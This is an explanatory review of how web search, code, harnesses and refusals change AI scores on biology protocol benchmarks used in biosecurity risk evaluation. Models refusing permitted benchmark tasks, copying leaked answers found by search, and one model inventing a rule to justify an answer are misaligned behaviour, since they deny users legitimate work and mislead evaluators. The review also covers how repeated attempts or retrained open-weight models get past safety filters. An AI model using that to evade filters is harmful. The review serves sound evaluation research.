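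The benchmark's figure-reading test has a similar gap that search is unlikely to explain. In one version of the test, the model receives the image that contains the answer, so it has nothing to look up. GPT-5.2 answered 57 of 101 of these questions correctly without tools and 67 in its best listed run, which used tools. The difference could be due to chance or to the model using code to enlarge part of an image. Some of the 7 extra protocol tasks that GPT-5.2 solved with tools may also have nothing to do with search.

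### Finding a source and reading it

LitQA3, another part of *LABBench2*, has 168 questions that each depend on the full text of a particular research paper, which the model has to find itself. GPT-5.2 Pro has the highest score, 85.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 81.5% with tools, and 79.9% in the outside repeat. Laurent and colleagues found that tools helped especially on this kind of task and on questions about patents and clinical trials.

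The figure and table tests, FigQA2 and TableQA2, separate finding a source from reading it. Each question comes in three versions, one with the image of the figure or table, one with the whole paper as a PDF, and one with only the question. The scores below are the best that Laurent and colleagues list for each version.

| What the model gets | FigQA2 | TableQA2 |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
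| The whole paper | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| The question alone | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

GPT-5.2 lost 2 points when it had to locate the figure inside a paper, and another 22 when it also had to find the paper. For tables, the corresponding losses were 7 and 18 points, though a different model led each version. Each test has about 100 questions, so the losses of 2 and 7 points could be due to chance. The losses of 22 and 18 points are each about three standard errors.

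These scores also give a rough estimate of how often the search succeeded. If GPT-5.2 answered correctly only when it found the right paper, and read the papers it found as well as the ones the testers gave it, then it found the right paper, with a readable figure, about two-thirds of the time (42.6/64.4). If it guessed some answers correctly without the paper, its search succeeded less often.

Even when given the image, the model answered a third of the figure questions incorrectly. Tables are easy to read, so most of the errors in the hardest version come from failing to find the right table. This matters for protocols because papers often put quantities and settings in tables. They also put detailed methods in supplementary files, which are harder to use. The best score on SuppQA2, which tests questions about such files, is only 36.8%, so a model may find the right paper and still miss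 a detail such as a temperature. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the variety of file types, from spreadsheets to PDFs, largely explains the low scores.

Testers cannot create a similar comparison by removing the file from ProtocolQA2, because the error exists only in the altered copy. A model that searched for the protocol would find the correct version. To measure how well models find protocols, testers need another kind of task, such as giving one setting in a named method or writing a complete plan.

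### Other protocol tests with and without search

Protocol tests have rarely isolated the effect of search. *BioPlanner* gave the models no search tool in its shuffled-list test, and comparing the retrieval agent in *BioProBench* with a plain model would not show the effect of search alone.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) has a more direct comparison, in which OpenAI tested deep research with and without browsing on several sets of biology questions. Deep research searches the web in many steps and writes a report. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, trained to browse.

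On the open-ended version of the original ProtocolQA, the released system scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, a difference of about one question in 108. On BioLP-bench, a published test in which the model finds mistakes in protocols, scores with and without browsing differed by 2 points. Its 800 questions come from only 11 protocols, so its results are less precise than those from 800 independent questions would be. In both tests, the model already had the protocol, as in ProtocolQA2.

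OpenAI also used a private set of multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It reports that browsing raised the score by 4 points, but gives the scores "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, which would be a loss, so one of the two statements must be wrong. On another private set, of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, OpenAI says browsing helped because the model found useful information, but it gives no score without browsing.

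Deep research is more than a year old, and newer models may search better. They may also have learned more in training, which would leave less for search to add. Either way, these results and those from ProtocolQA2 suggest that search raises scores little when a model is given the faulty protocol and only has to explain what went wrong.

### Newer models have no comparison without search

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes two protocol tests. In the first, a model finds and corrects errors. In the second, which Benchling created, it extends an online protocol. The models could run code, edit files and search the web in both tests.

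| Model | Finding and correcting errors | Extending a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.6% | 62.3% |

Anthropic reports no runs without tools for either test, so we can't tell how much search contributed. It does report them for other tests in the same card. On GDP.pdf, a set of professional tasks in which the model receives the documents, Opus 5 scored 83.4% without tools and 85.5% with code and an image cropper. Tools again made only a small difference when the testers supplied the source, although these tools did not include search.

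With the same kinds of tools, Opus 5 scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.8 at extending protocols and 1.5 points higher at correcting them. Anthropic does not say how many questions either test has, so the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. Both models had web search, so access to it alone can't explain the larger gain. Opus 5 may use search better, or it may just be better at the task.

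### What search can add when the answer is unpublished

A search engine should help least when nobody has published the answer. BenchBench-Protocol comes close to this case because its answers come from scientists' own changes on Benchling, which a model would not normally find online. But Sivakumar and colleagues gave every model internet access, so this study also had no run without search.

Suppose a scientist wants to replace Taq with a high-fidelity PCR enzyme. A model can find the new temperature by searching. But Taq also leaves an extra letter at the end of each DNA copy, and one common cloning method depends on that letter. Most high-fidelity enzymes do not leave it, so a cloning step later in the protocol may fail. The model can look this up too, but only if it first notices the cloning step and thinks to check whether the new enzyme affects it. The rubrics in BenchBench-Protocol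 give credit for handling these later effects of a change.

Some other answers depend on the scientist's own laboratory, such as which instrument was free or how an earlier attempt turned out, and search cannot supply these. A colleague would ask, but the models had to answer in one turn. Sivakumar and colleagues think that letting models ask clarifying questions might improve the scores.

Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, with a 95% interval from 56.8% to 61.5%. This is its average partial credit across 149 tasks, not the share of tasks it solved. The grader gives each rubric item 0, 1 or 2, multiplies that by the item's weight, and divides the total by the maximum possible. For example, if three items have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and receive 2, 1 and 0, the score is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The researchers deliberately chose difficult tasks, and nobody has measured how well experts do on them, so the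 score does not mean that the model has 59% of an expert's ability.

Searching a lot did not guarantee a good score. Grok 4.5 read the most text of the eight models the researchers could compare, probably because it searched so much, but it ranked seventh of nine overall. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

Each model answered every task ten times. When the researchers counted only the best of the ten answers, Opus 5's score rose from 59.2% to 75.3%. The model could often produce a better answer with the same tools, although it may have found different pages each time. A scientist would have to recognise the best answer without the rubric, and even the best answers missed about a quarter of the credit.

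*Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, by Singhal, a Benchling co-founder who worked on the benchmark, describes some typical errors. Models treated a measurement as a result without considering calibration, treated a sample as pure despite visible signs that it was not, and missed small changes in technique that can ruin an experiment. General advice on all of these is easy to find online, but a model has to recognise that it applies to the case at hand. If the model detects no problem, nothing prompts it to search for a solution.

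### How search can leak the answer

When a search tool raises a score, the model may have found the answer to the test rather than information that helps to solve it, a problem called search-time leakage. Unlike ordinary contamination, in which a model saw the test during training, search-time leakage can affect a model whose training data did not include the test.

Search is especially likely to inflate scores on tests that hide an error in a published protocol. In the DNA example, the model could paste a sentence from the supplied file into a search engine, find the original on protocols.io, and compare the two versions to see that "water" had become "wash buffer". It would get full marks without knowing why the change matters. This method would not help a scientist who had followed the published protocol correctly and still got no DNA, because there would be no difference to find.

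The model could also find the answer key, and this is easier because Laurent and colleagues released the *LABBench2* questions on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets. They released the questions so that others could use them, which also makes the benchmark easier to check.

Some sources are harder to classify as leakage. The manual for the filter column also says to use water in the last step. A model that reads it has found the correct step, but a sensible scientist would read the manual too. Another laboratory's version of the same protocol falls somewhere between the manual and clear leakage. Testers have to decide in advance which of these sources count as leakage, or two testers could inspect the same run and reach different conclusions.

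The ProtocolQA2 scores limit how much leakage there can have been. If Gemini 3 Pro had routinely found the originals and compared them with the altered files, it should have scored far above 61.6%. But its net gain was only 10 tasks, and leakage could account for several of those. Calculating the gap between scores with and without tools separately for published and unpublished protocols would help test for this. A larger gap on the published ones would suggest leakage, although it could also arise because well-known methods have more useful pages written about them. The unpublished group would probably be small, and with 25 tasks the standard error of an unpaired gap is about 14 points.

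### A measured case from cybersecurity

OpenAI measured leakage in capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a secret text, the flag. People who solve a challenge often publish their solution, sometimes including the flag. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges and looked for runs in which deep research had found hints or solutions online.

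| Level of challenge | Success with browsing | After removing runs with leaked help |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After OpenAI removed those runs, the system did about equally well with and without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing had appeared to help mainly because of leakage. The apparent gain of about 18 points at university level therefore reflected little or no real improvement in skill.

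Browsing may affect protocol tests differently. A flag is a single string that a model can copy, but a protocol answer usually needs an explanation, and a manual can give real help without containing the answer. OpenAI did not report a similar count of leaked answers for its protocol tests. It argued that leakage must have been minor because scores with and without browsing were nearly the same. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since scores could differ by only one question even if the model found several leaked answers, provided misleading pages caused it to miss a similar number of other questions.

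### Blocking, checking and keeping tests private

Testers can block pages that contain answers. Anthropic publishes its lists of blocked addresses for two general tests, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. The list for Humanity's Last Exam has more than 50 entries, including all of Hugging Face, several research papers, study-help websites, individual posts on X and a discussion on Hacker News. For BrowseComp, the harness also blocks any page that contains the test's name.

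The length of the first list shows how far test answers can spread, and a list can only include copies that someone has found. Filtering by the name of the test would miss an unaltered protocol, because the original page would not normally mention the test. Blocking all of protocols.io would exclude many originals, but it would also remove one of the best sources for legitimate research. Blocking only the source of each question, plus any page that closely matches the supplied file, would be more precise, but the model might still find the same method in a thesis or a manual.

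Testers can also check the record of each run for leaked answers afterwards, and the score depends on how they treat the ones they find. OpenAI removed the affected runs, whereas Anthropic, in one set of BrowseComp tests, counted them as wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 tasks right and 15 of those involved leaked answers, counting the 15 as wrong gives a score of 45%, while removing them gives 45 out of 85, or 53%. Counting them as wrong may understate what the model would have scored without the leak, because it might have solved some of them unaided. Removing them assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, but tasks with published solutions may be unusually easy or hard.

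Anthropic ran these checks with another Claude model and an automated pipeline, which can cover far more runs than people could read. An automated checker should easily spot an answer key, but it may miss cases where the model read the original protocol and then explained the error in its own words.

The most reliable protection is to use questions and protocols that have never been online. OpenAI did this with its virology and tacit-knowledge sets, and later with TroubleshootingBench. Experts need a lot of time to write such questions, so the sets tend to be small. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for mistakes. An unpublished protocol may differ only slightly from a published one, and if the error is in a step that both share, the model can still find the correct version online.

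## How code, calculators and databases change scores

Search adds little when a model already has the faulty protocol, but many protocols need exact work on DNA sequences, which a short program does far better than a language model. Two parts of *LABBench2* test this work. SeqQA2 has 400 questions about DNA and protein sequences, such as how to design primers for a PCR. A biologist wrote 20 question templates, and Laurent and colleagues filled each one with 20 different sequences or sets of data. CloningQA has only 14 tasks, but each requires a complete plan for molecular cloning, the routine work of joining pieces of DNA so that bacteria can copy the result. The model has to choose the DNA pieces and enzymes and list every step.

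### Checking answers by program

Many different primers can copy the same stretch of DNA, so a fixed answer key would mark good designs wrong. Laurent and colleagues therefore wrote a checking program for each type of question. For primers, the program simulates the PCR using the model's design and checks the result. In CloningQA, the model writes its plan in a simple formal language, and a program checks the parts and then simulates the whole procedure.

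Grading by simulation avoids relying on a grading model that may mark more generously than another. It is also strict, because one wrong letter can fail an otherwise sensible design. A simulation cannot show whether the experiment would work in the lab.

### What code adds

The GC content of a primer is the share of its letters that are G or C. The primer ATGCGTACCTGAAGTCCATG has five of each letter, so its GC content is 50%. A rough rule for short primers gives the melting temperature as 2 °C for each A or T plus 4 °C for each G or C, which here is 20 + 40 = 60 °C. A model that miscounts and finds 12 letters that are G or C will answer 64 °C, even if it applies the rule correctly. Counting letters is error-prone for a model because a single token often holds several of them. With code, the model only has to write a line that counts them.

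Copying errors are a problem too. A model that copies each letter correctly 99.5% of the time would copy a pair of primers totaling 40 letters without a mistake about 82% of the time, but it would almost never do so for a sequence of 3,000 letters.

Tools raised scores substantially on both SeqQA2 and CloningQA and narrowed the differences between models. Laurent and colleagues think this was probably due to code, though the models also had web search. Scores rose especially on calculation questions, such as those about GC content and the speed of enzyme reactions. Questions that involve finding or changing a particular short stretch within a longer sequence, including primer design, were the hardest for every model. Questions about a property of the whole sequence, such as how repetitive it is, were easier.

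A simple calculation shows why code narrows the differences between models. Let k be the chance that a model chooses the right operation and e the chance that it carries the operation out exactly, so that its score is k × e. Suppose one model has k = 0.85 and e = 0.8, and another has k = 0.9 and e = 0.4. Without code, they score 68% and 36%. If code raises e to 0.98 for both, they score 83% and 88%. The difference shrinks from 32 points to 5, and the second model is now ahead because its weakness was in carrying out operations exactly, not in biology.

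Scores also depend on how the model receives the sequence. Most models did slightly better on SeqQA2 when the sequence was in the question than when it was in a file. On CloningQA, however, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools did better with files. Those sequences often have 3,000 letters or more, and a program can read a file directly, whereas a model given the sequence in its question may have to retype it into the program. CloningQA has only 14 tasks, which is too few for fine comparisons. GPT-5.2 with tools solved 4 of them (28.6%), with a standard error of 12.5 points.

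### Why databases are harder than web pages

Some SeqQA2 and CloningQA questions also have a version where the model has to fetch the sequence itself. All the models scored very poorly on these, even with tools. The analysis is the same in both versions, so the difficulty must come mostly from getting the right sequence. GPT-5.2 without tools scored 9.5% on the SeqQA2 version, which is expected because it could only recall sequences from memory.

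DbQA2 tests database access more broadly, with 86 questions. Laurent and colleagues had a language model analyse 1,000 recent biology papers to find which databases scientists use, then chose 43 sources. Experts wrote questions about obscure details in these sources to prevent models from relying on their training. This seems to have worked, since GPT-5.2 without tools got only 6 of the 86 right. Even when models had tools, DbQA2 was among the hardest parts of the benchmark.

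A database lookup needs the right identifier, whereas a web search can work with a vague query and usually finds a page that explains what it covers. If the model uses the wrong identifier, the database returns the wrong record in the same format as the right one, with no sign of an error. For example, people have one insulin gene but mice have two, Ins1 and Ins2. A scientist who wants "the mouse insulin gene" has to choose between them, and then between separate records for the gene, its RNA and the protein.

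*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) reports that some databases let a person filter records with a few clicks but offer no equivalent for a program. An agent may need hundreds of lines of code to query several systems, match identifiers, fetch results page by page and apply the filters itself. Luebbert's team built VirBench, a set of 120 requests for records from a public database of virus sequences that laboratories use to track outbreaks. Six agents with ordinary tools had average accuracies from 16.9% to 91.3%. They returned too few records when they stopped partway through a long list and too many when they applied a filter wrongly. Accuracy fell as requests became more complex, especially with more than three or four filters.

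The answers also varied between runs. One request had 266 matching records, and Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 of them in three runs with the same wording. A scientist who ran it only once might not notice that most of the data was missing.

The team then gave the agents a dedicated program that applies the filters, fetches the pages one by one and matches the records the same way every time. Accuracy rose above 90% for every agent and reached 99.7% for GPT-5.5. The weakest agent gained more than 73 points, although its model was unchanged and it had tools in both conditions.

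The same team made the test and the program, and designed the program for this one database, so these gains are probably larger than a typical tool would give. Anthropic published Luebbert's essay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supplied tokens for the tests, according to HPI, a German institute that took part. Luebbert thinks agents may soon navigate such databases well enough not to need the program for accuracy, though using it might still be cheaper and easier to check.

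### The same biology with and without code

When a model fails a task that requires code, it may lack the biological knowledge or it may have failed to write and run the program. *Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces DISSECT, a benchmark of nine biosecurity tasks for agents, to try to separate these causes. It includes two ablation pairs, one in molecular biology and one in biosecurity reasoning. The two versions in each pair have identical scientific content, but only one requires code.

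A harmless pair of this kind could use the primer from the earlier example. In one version, the model reads a short DNA sequence and picks which of several primers would bind to it. In the other, it opens a file with the same sequence, writes a program to find the binding site and saves the answer in a required format. A model that picks the right primer in the first version could still fail the second by saving its file in the wrong folder.

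Some models that scored near the maximum without code fell almost to the bottom when the task required it. The model that looked best at biology could also differ between the two versions. Under the earlier formula, a model with k = 0.95 that runs a working program only 10% of the time would score about 10%, while a model with k = 0.7 that always runs one would score 70%.

On tasks that mainly needed reasoning, code tools could make the results worse. A model with a programming environment may turn a question of judgement into a calculation, or spend its effort fixing a program. The benchmark does not show which happened, but other tests show that a model can calculate correctly after making a wrong decision. *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, describes a task in which two equally good methods had measured the stability of the same proteins, and the right answer was to average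 the two values. In one failed run, Claude Opus 4.8 took the lower value each time and justified this with a rule it had made up, a mistake that better code would not have prevented.

DISSECT describes its evidence as preliminary, and it comes from only two pairs. Two pairs are enough to show that the collapse can happen, but not how often it does across biology. It is also hard to isolate the effect of code, because a version with code usually has more steps and a longer prompt, and each of these could lower a score.

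*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports similar evidence from another field. In one test, a model received a paper and its files but could not run anything. It identified the expected result in 73 of 85 cases, and a grading model scored its understanding of the claims at 4.88 out of 5. It was weaker at recovering the exact steps that would reproduce the result. Identifying a result that is in the supplied paper is fairly easy, so these findings do not show deep knowledge, but they do show that understanding a method and carrying it out are separate skills.

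A low tool-enabled score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks biological knowledge. The model may be able to use that knowledge as soon as someone supplies a better tool or does the coding. Testers can look for the cause of each failure by reading the record of the run. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of computational biology, classifies failures using a fixed list of labels, which includes failure to get the necessary software working, use of the wrong scientific method, and use of the right method with the wrong settings. If most failures are software failures, more biology training would probably not help much.

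### How much the harness matters

The same model can score differently in different harnesses. Wang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and harness on 111 tasks that involved interpreting experimental data. Claude Opus 5 got 50.3% of its attempted tasks right in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, about 45% in Mini-SWE-Agent and 43.0% in PI. GPT-5.5 scored 37% in OpenAI's Codex and 29% in PI.

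Models do not always score highest in their own company's harness. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 44.6% in PI but only 37% in Claude Code. Some of the differences between harnesses may be chance, since the test has only 111 tasks. Some also come from refusals, because these scores exclude refused tasks and a model may refuse different tasks in different harnesses.

Tests that change one part of a harness at a time are more informative. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) uses the same 205 questions to compare several versions of an agent system for analysing biological data. Among the versions that used the same model, switching off the persistent memory, where the agent keeps notes from earlier steps, lowered the score most. Without this memory, details from those steps exist only in the text the model is currently working with, and the agent can lose them during a long analysis. Such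 a failure would look like a gap in knowledge to someone who saw only the final answer.

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* compares common ways of letting a model call tools in chemistry and materials science. It reports that the choice among them had surprisingly little effect, and that the fit between the tools and the task mattered much more. This agrees with the VirBench result, in which a program built for one database made more difference than the choice of model. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), which offers models 1,780 scientific tools, agents with tools did better than models that only reasoned, but they still had trouble with long sequences of tool calls.

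A score from a single general-purpose harness is closer to a lower limit on a model's ability, so testers who want to know the most a model can do should try several harnesses and include tools made for the task.

### Refusals can look like missing ability

A refusal earns no marks, so it can look the same as a wrong answer on a chart of scores. DISSECT includes cases in which models refused a question when they had a tool interface but answered it without tools. The scientific content did not change, so adding tools lowered the score without making the model less able to answer.

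One possible reason is that an agent produces more text, and each step gives the model or a filter another chance to stop the task. If each step carried an independent 2% chance of refusal, a 20-step task would fail this way about 33% of the time. Models may also treat a request as more dangerous when they can take actions as well as write text.

AI companies also run filters that block a request before the model can answer it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 61 tasks adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and most refusals came from the filters. For example, GPT-5.5 declined 4% of the tasks and the filter blocked another 40%, so the results do not show what the model knows about the blocked tasks. Many of the 61 tasks mention pathogens or toxins, and the researchers do not claim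 that a model should accept all of them.

Refusals also affect CloningQA scores. When Generality Labs reran the 14 cloning tasks by Laurent and colleagues, GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds and again got 4 right. If it declined 6, it solved 50% of the 8 it attempted, compared with 29% of all 14, although 8 tasks are too few for a reliable estimate of its ability to plan cloning.

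Refusals can even reverse the apparent effect of tools on a score. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks without tools and gets 50 right. With tools, it refuses 30 of the tasks and gets 42 of the other 70 right. If refusals are excluded, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. But if 45 of its 50 correct answers without tools were among those same 70 tasks, its accuracy on them falls from about 64% to 60%.

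| How the tester counts | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as failures | 50/100 = 50% | 42/100 = 42% | −8 points |
| Refusals are left out | 50/100 = 50% | 42/70 = 60% | +10 points |
| Only the 70 tasks that the model attempted both times | 45/70 = 64% | 42/70 = 60% | −4 points |

Tools seem to hurt if refusals count as failures, and to help if refusals are left out. In this example, they seem to help only because the model refused mostly hard tasks. On the 70 tasks it attempted in both settings, it did slightly worse with tools. But if only 33 of its correct answers without tools had been on those tasks, it would have scored 13 points higher on them with tools than without.

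Real rankings change in the same way. Opus 5 in Claude Code ranked first in the test by Wang and colleagues when they left refusals out. When they counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 42.3% and Grok 4.6, in xAI's own harness, ranked first with 44.1%. Opus 5 had refused 17% of its attempts and Grok 4.6 less than 1%. On one category of questions, with refusals left out, Opus 4.8 scored 100% in PI but 58% in Claude Code, because in PI it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code.

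A test of how useful a product is should count refusals as failures, because a refusal gives the user nothing. To measure ability, a tester should compare scores on the tasks the model attempted in both settings and report how many it refused. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a related test, reports correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, so readers can calculate the score either way.

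### Agents against PhD biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) shows how well tool-using agents can perform when the tools fit the work. It tested eight models on three biology tasks. The first is to design DNA fragments for a routine assembly, and the second is to program a liquid-handling laboratory robot. The third is a dual-use design task, meaning that the skill has both protective and harmful uses, and it has no published method. Programs score the answers and give partial credit.

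For comparison, biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience did the same tasks. They had at least a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years in Python programming. They could spend up to five hours on each task and could not use AI.

| Task | Biologists' average | Range of the agents' averages | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% (12 people) | 70% to 100% | Three models refused at least half of their attempts |
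| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% (9 people) | 51% to 100% | Only GPT-5.4 refused any |
| Dual-use design | 22% (13 people) | 39% to 78%, for four models | The other four refused all or more than 90% of their attempts |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every agent outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For the dual-use task, this conclusion can only apply to the four models that mostly attempted it. The scores exclude refusals, so a perfect score for fragment design can be based on fewer than half of the attempts, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6.

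The comparison also favours the agents. All three tasks ask for code, but a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated web tool or by hand. Some experts made programming mistakes, and the researchers corrected only simple ones, such as wrong indentation. The experts' low scores therefore partly reflect weak coding, just as a model's low score can. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting people use their usual tools. They also suspect that feedback after the first task would have raised the experts' later scores. Only nine to 13 people did each task, and their results varied widely.

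Even so, a test in a real laboratory supports the results for the robot. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote the robot's instructions for a routine DNA assembly with a commercial kit. A person told the model where the materials were, ran its code and pasted any error messages back. The model usually corrected an error after seeing the message once. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA.

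The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model had a simulator for checking its code but did not always use it thoroughly, whereas in the laboratory a person kept sending errors back to the model until the code ran.

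## Which test setting matches realistic misuse

A model's results depend heavily on its tools and harness, so anyone testing whether it could help with misuse has to decide which tools and harness to give it. One view is that the model should have every tool a malicious user would have.

### The argument for testing with tools

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A misuse test should set an upper limit on what a malicious user could get from the model.
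2. A malicious user has a product that can search the web and run code.
3. A model does better at protocol planning when it can search and run code than when it works from memory.
4. A closed-book score therefore understates the risk.

No test can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, though it is sensible to aim for one when deciding whether the model needs extra safeguards, because underestimating a dangerous model is worse than overestimating a harmless one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or a different harness could bring out more capability. Giving the model tools usually brings the results closer to its true maximum, but nobody knows how close. A cautious developer can allow for this by acting at a score somewhat below the one that would worry it.

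The limit also depends on the user. OpenAI defined its High level in biology as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe harm. Testing a model with a harness that only a specialist could build may overstate how much help a novice would get.

The claim that users have search and code is mostly true of consumer products. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT browses the web by default, but many requests through the API, the interface for software developers, do not involve browsing. OpenAI therefore measured the model's factual errors both with and without browsing. ChatGPT agent, the product in the earlier card, could always browse and also run code.

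A product can change during testing, though. Eight members of SecureBio's team tested ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT site. Partway through, the product apparently stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. On the affected questions, it did worse than o3, an older OpenAI model. Someone who used the product a week earlier or later might have had a more capable assistant than the one SecureBio tested.

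Whether tools improve the answer depends on the task. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o3 scored 54% without browsing and 95% with it. That 41-point gap is far larger than those on ProtocolQA2, where the model already has the protocol. SecureBio found the same pattern in ChatGPT agent, which performed about as well as o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining several sources. On ten questions that needed a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This is weak evidence, because a score of 4 out of 10 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in a comparison with o3.

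Tools can also lower a score by leading the model to misleading pages or triggering refusals. A user who notices this can switch them off. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without tools and 60 with them, and 45 tasks are solved in both settings. A user who tries both and can tell right answers from wrong ones gets 65 correct answers. To measure the most a user could obtain, testers should therefore run both settings and publish the results for each task.

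### Four objections

Some people would avoid any service that records what they do. They could use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the conversation. A test with live web search would overstate their access, but an offline user can still run Python and save papers and manuals beforehand for the model to search. In the earlier PCR example, the enzyme's manual saved on a laptop would be enough to correct the annealing temperature. The closest test for this user is search in a fixed collection, plus code. The user may also have altered the model. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that people could retrain open-weight models or connect them to outside tools to get around their safeguards.

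The opposite objection is that users of commercial products have less access than a test assumes, because the provider can filter and monitor what the model does. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful activity and uses automated and human review to look for misuse. More recently, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

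These measures reduce the risk, but they are a reason to run a second test rather than to remove tools from the first. Suppose a model with tools completes 60% of test tasks when the filter is off, and the filter stops 90% of requests. If task success and filtering are independent, 6% of first attempts succeed. A developer that tested only with the filter on would see the 6% and not know whether the model was weak or the filter was blocking a strong one. The difference matters when a filter fails. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past this filter is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a provider may close the account after the first few, but the 6% success rate for first attempts clearly doesn't measure the whole risk.

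A novice may also be unable to build a good harness, which is a fair objection to a test that uses a specialist's setup. Even professional testers get help with theirs. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness. But a novice can use a consumer product that comes with a harness, and the developer can test that product as it is. One person can also publish a good harness for others to download, and the Frontier Model Forum expects that non-experts may use agents to assemble new biological tools for themselves. A developer that tests only today's consumer product may therefore need to test the same model again a few months later.

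Some of the knowledge an experiment needs is not on the web, so closed-book and search-enabled tests of that knowledge may give similar results. But knowledge that seems to be missing from the web may just be hard to find. OpenAI saw some gain from browsing when it tested ChatGPT agent on its own private questions about tacit knowledge. Two virologists at SecureBio found that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, making information from obscure publications easier to reach.

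Where search adds nothing, testing with tools wastes money, but that is no reason to think the closed-book result is closer to what a user would get. Missing practical knowledge is a stronger reason to doubt that either score measures danger. Seven outside experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought its biological answers approached a specialist's level, but they also found wrong details that could set back a user with some experience by months and thousands of dollars.

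### The case for closed-book tests

A closed-book test is easier to repeat than a test with search, because the web can change between runs. SecureBio ran a late pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at least ten times on its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with no tools listed. The average score was 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points. The choice of questions adds an uncertainty of nearly 3 points, but this matters less when two models answer the same questions.

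Search-enabled scores are less stable than closed-book scores. OpenAI reported a score of 43% for a version of o3 with browsing on the open-ended ProtocolQA. A few months later, it published a lower figure for the same setup because it had removed more runs or pages that gave away answers. Anyone comparing the old figure with a newer model's score would have underestimated the newer model's progress. Closed-book scores don't need this correction because the model can't search for answers during the test.

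Closed-book tests also take less time. GPT-5.2 took about ten times as long per task on ProtocolQA2 with tools and high reasoning effort as without tools. In the same time, a tester could ask far more closed-book questions or repeat each one, which may matter more than realism if the aim is to compare ten models.

The best argument for closed-book tests is that they isolate what the model learned in training. OpenAI wrote in the ChatGPT agent card that many of its risk evaluations are meant to test whether the model can reason through a problem, not whether it can look up the answer. It also reported there that it left browsing out of its main hacking comparison to prevent lookups. Closed-book tests also make it possible to see how models themselves change over time. On SecureBio's World-Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, o3 scored 44% in mid-2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored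 about 68% without the Codex harness in June 2026. If the questions stayed the same, a better harness can't explain the rise.

A company that releases a model's weights can't control which tools people attach to them later, so it needs this information to understand what it is releasing. Developers of filtered open-weight models also need it to check whether the filtering worked.

### What a closed-book score can rule out

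A high closed-book score is already a reason for concern, because adding tools rarely makes a user worse off in the long run, since the user can ignore them. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored the human experts on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and a developer would not need a search-enabled run before taking that result seriously. The developer would still need other evidence to know whether the answers help a person in a laboratory.

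A low closed-book score is much harder to interpret. Suppose a developer would act if a model scored 50%, and a model scores 20% closed-book on questions about enzyme temperatures. With search, it finds the right manual for 70% of the questions and answers 80% of those correctly. It still gets 20% of the rest right. Its score with search is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, well above the developer's threshold.

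A low score without tools can partly reassure the developer if it knows roughly how much tools raise scores on similar tasks. The largest increase on ProtocolQA2 was about 18 points, so a model that scored 20% without tools on tasks like these would probably stay below 50% with them. But an increase as large as o3's on SimpleQA would take it to 61%. The estimate also has to come from a recent model with good tools, because an older one may understate how much search now helps.

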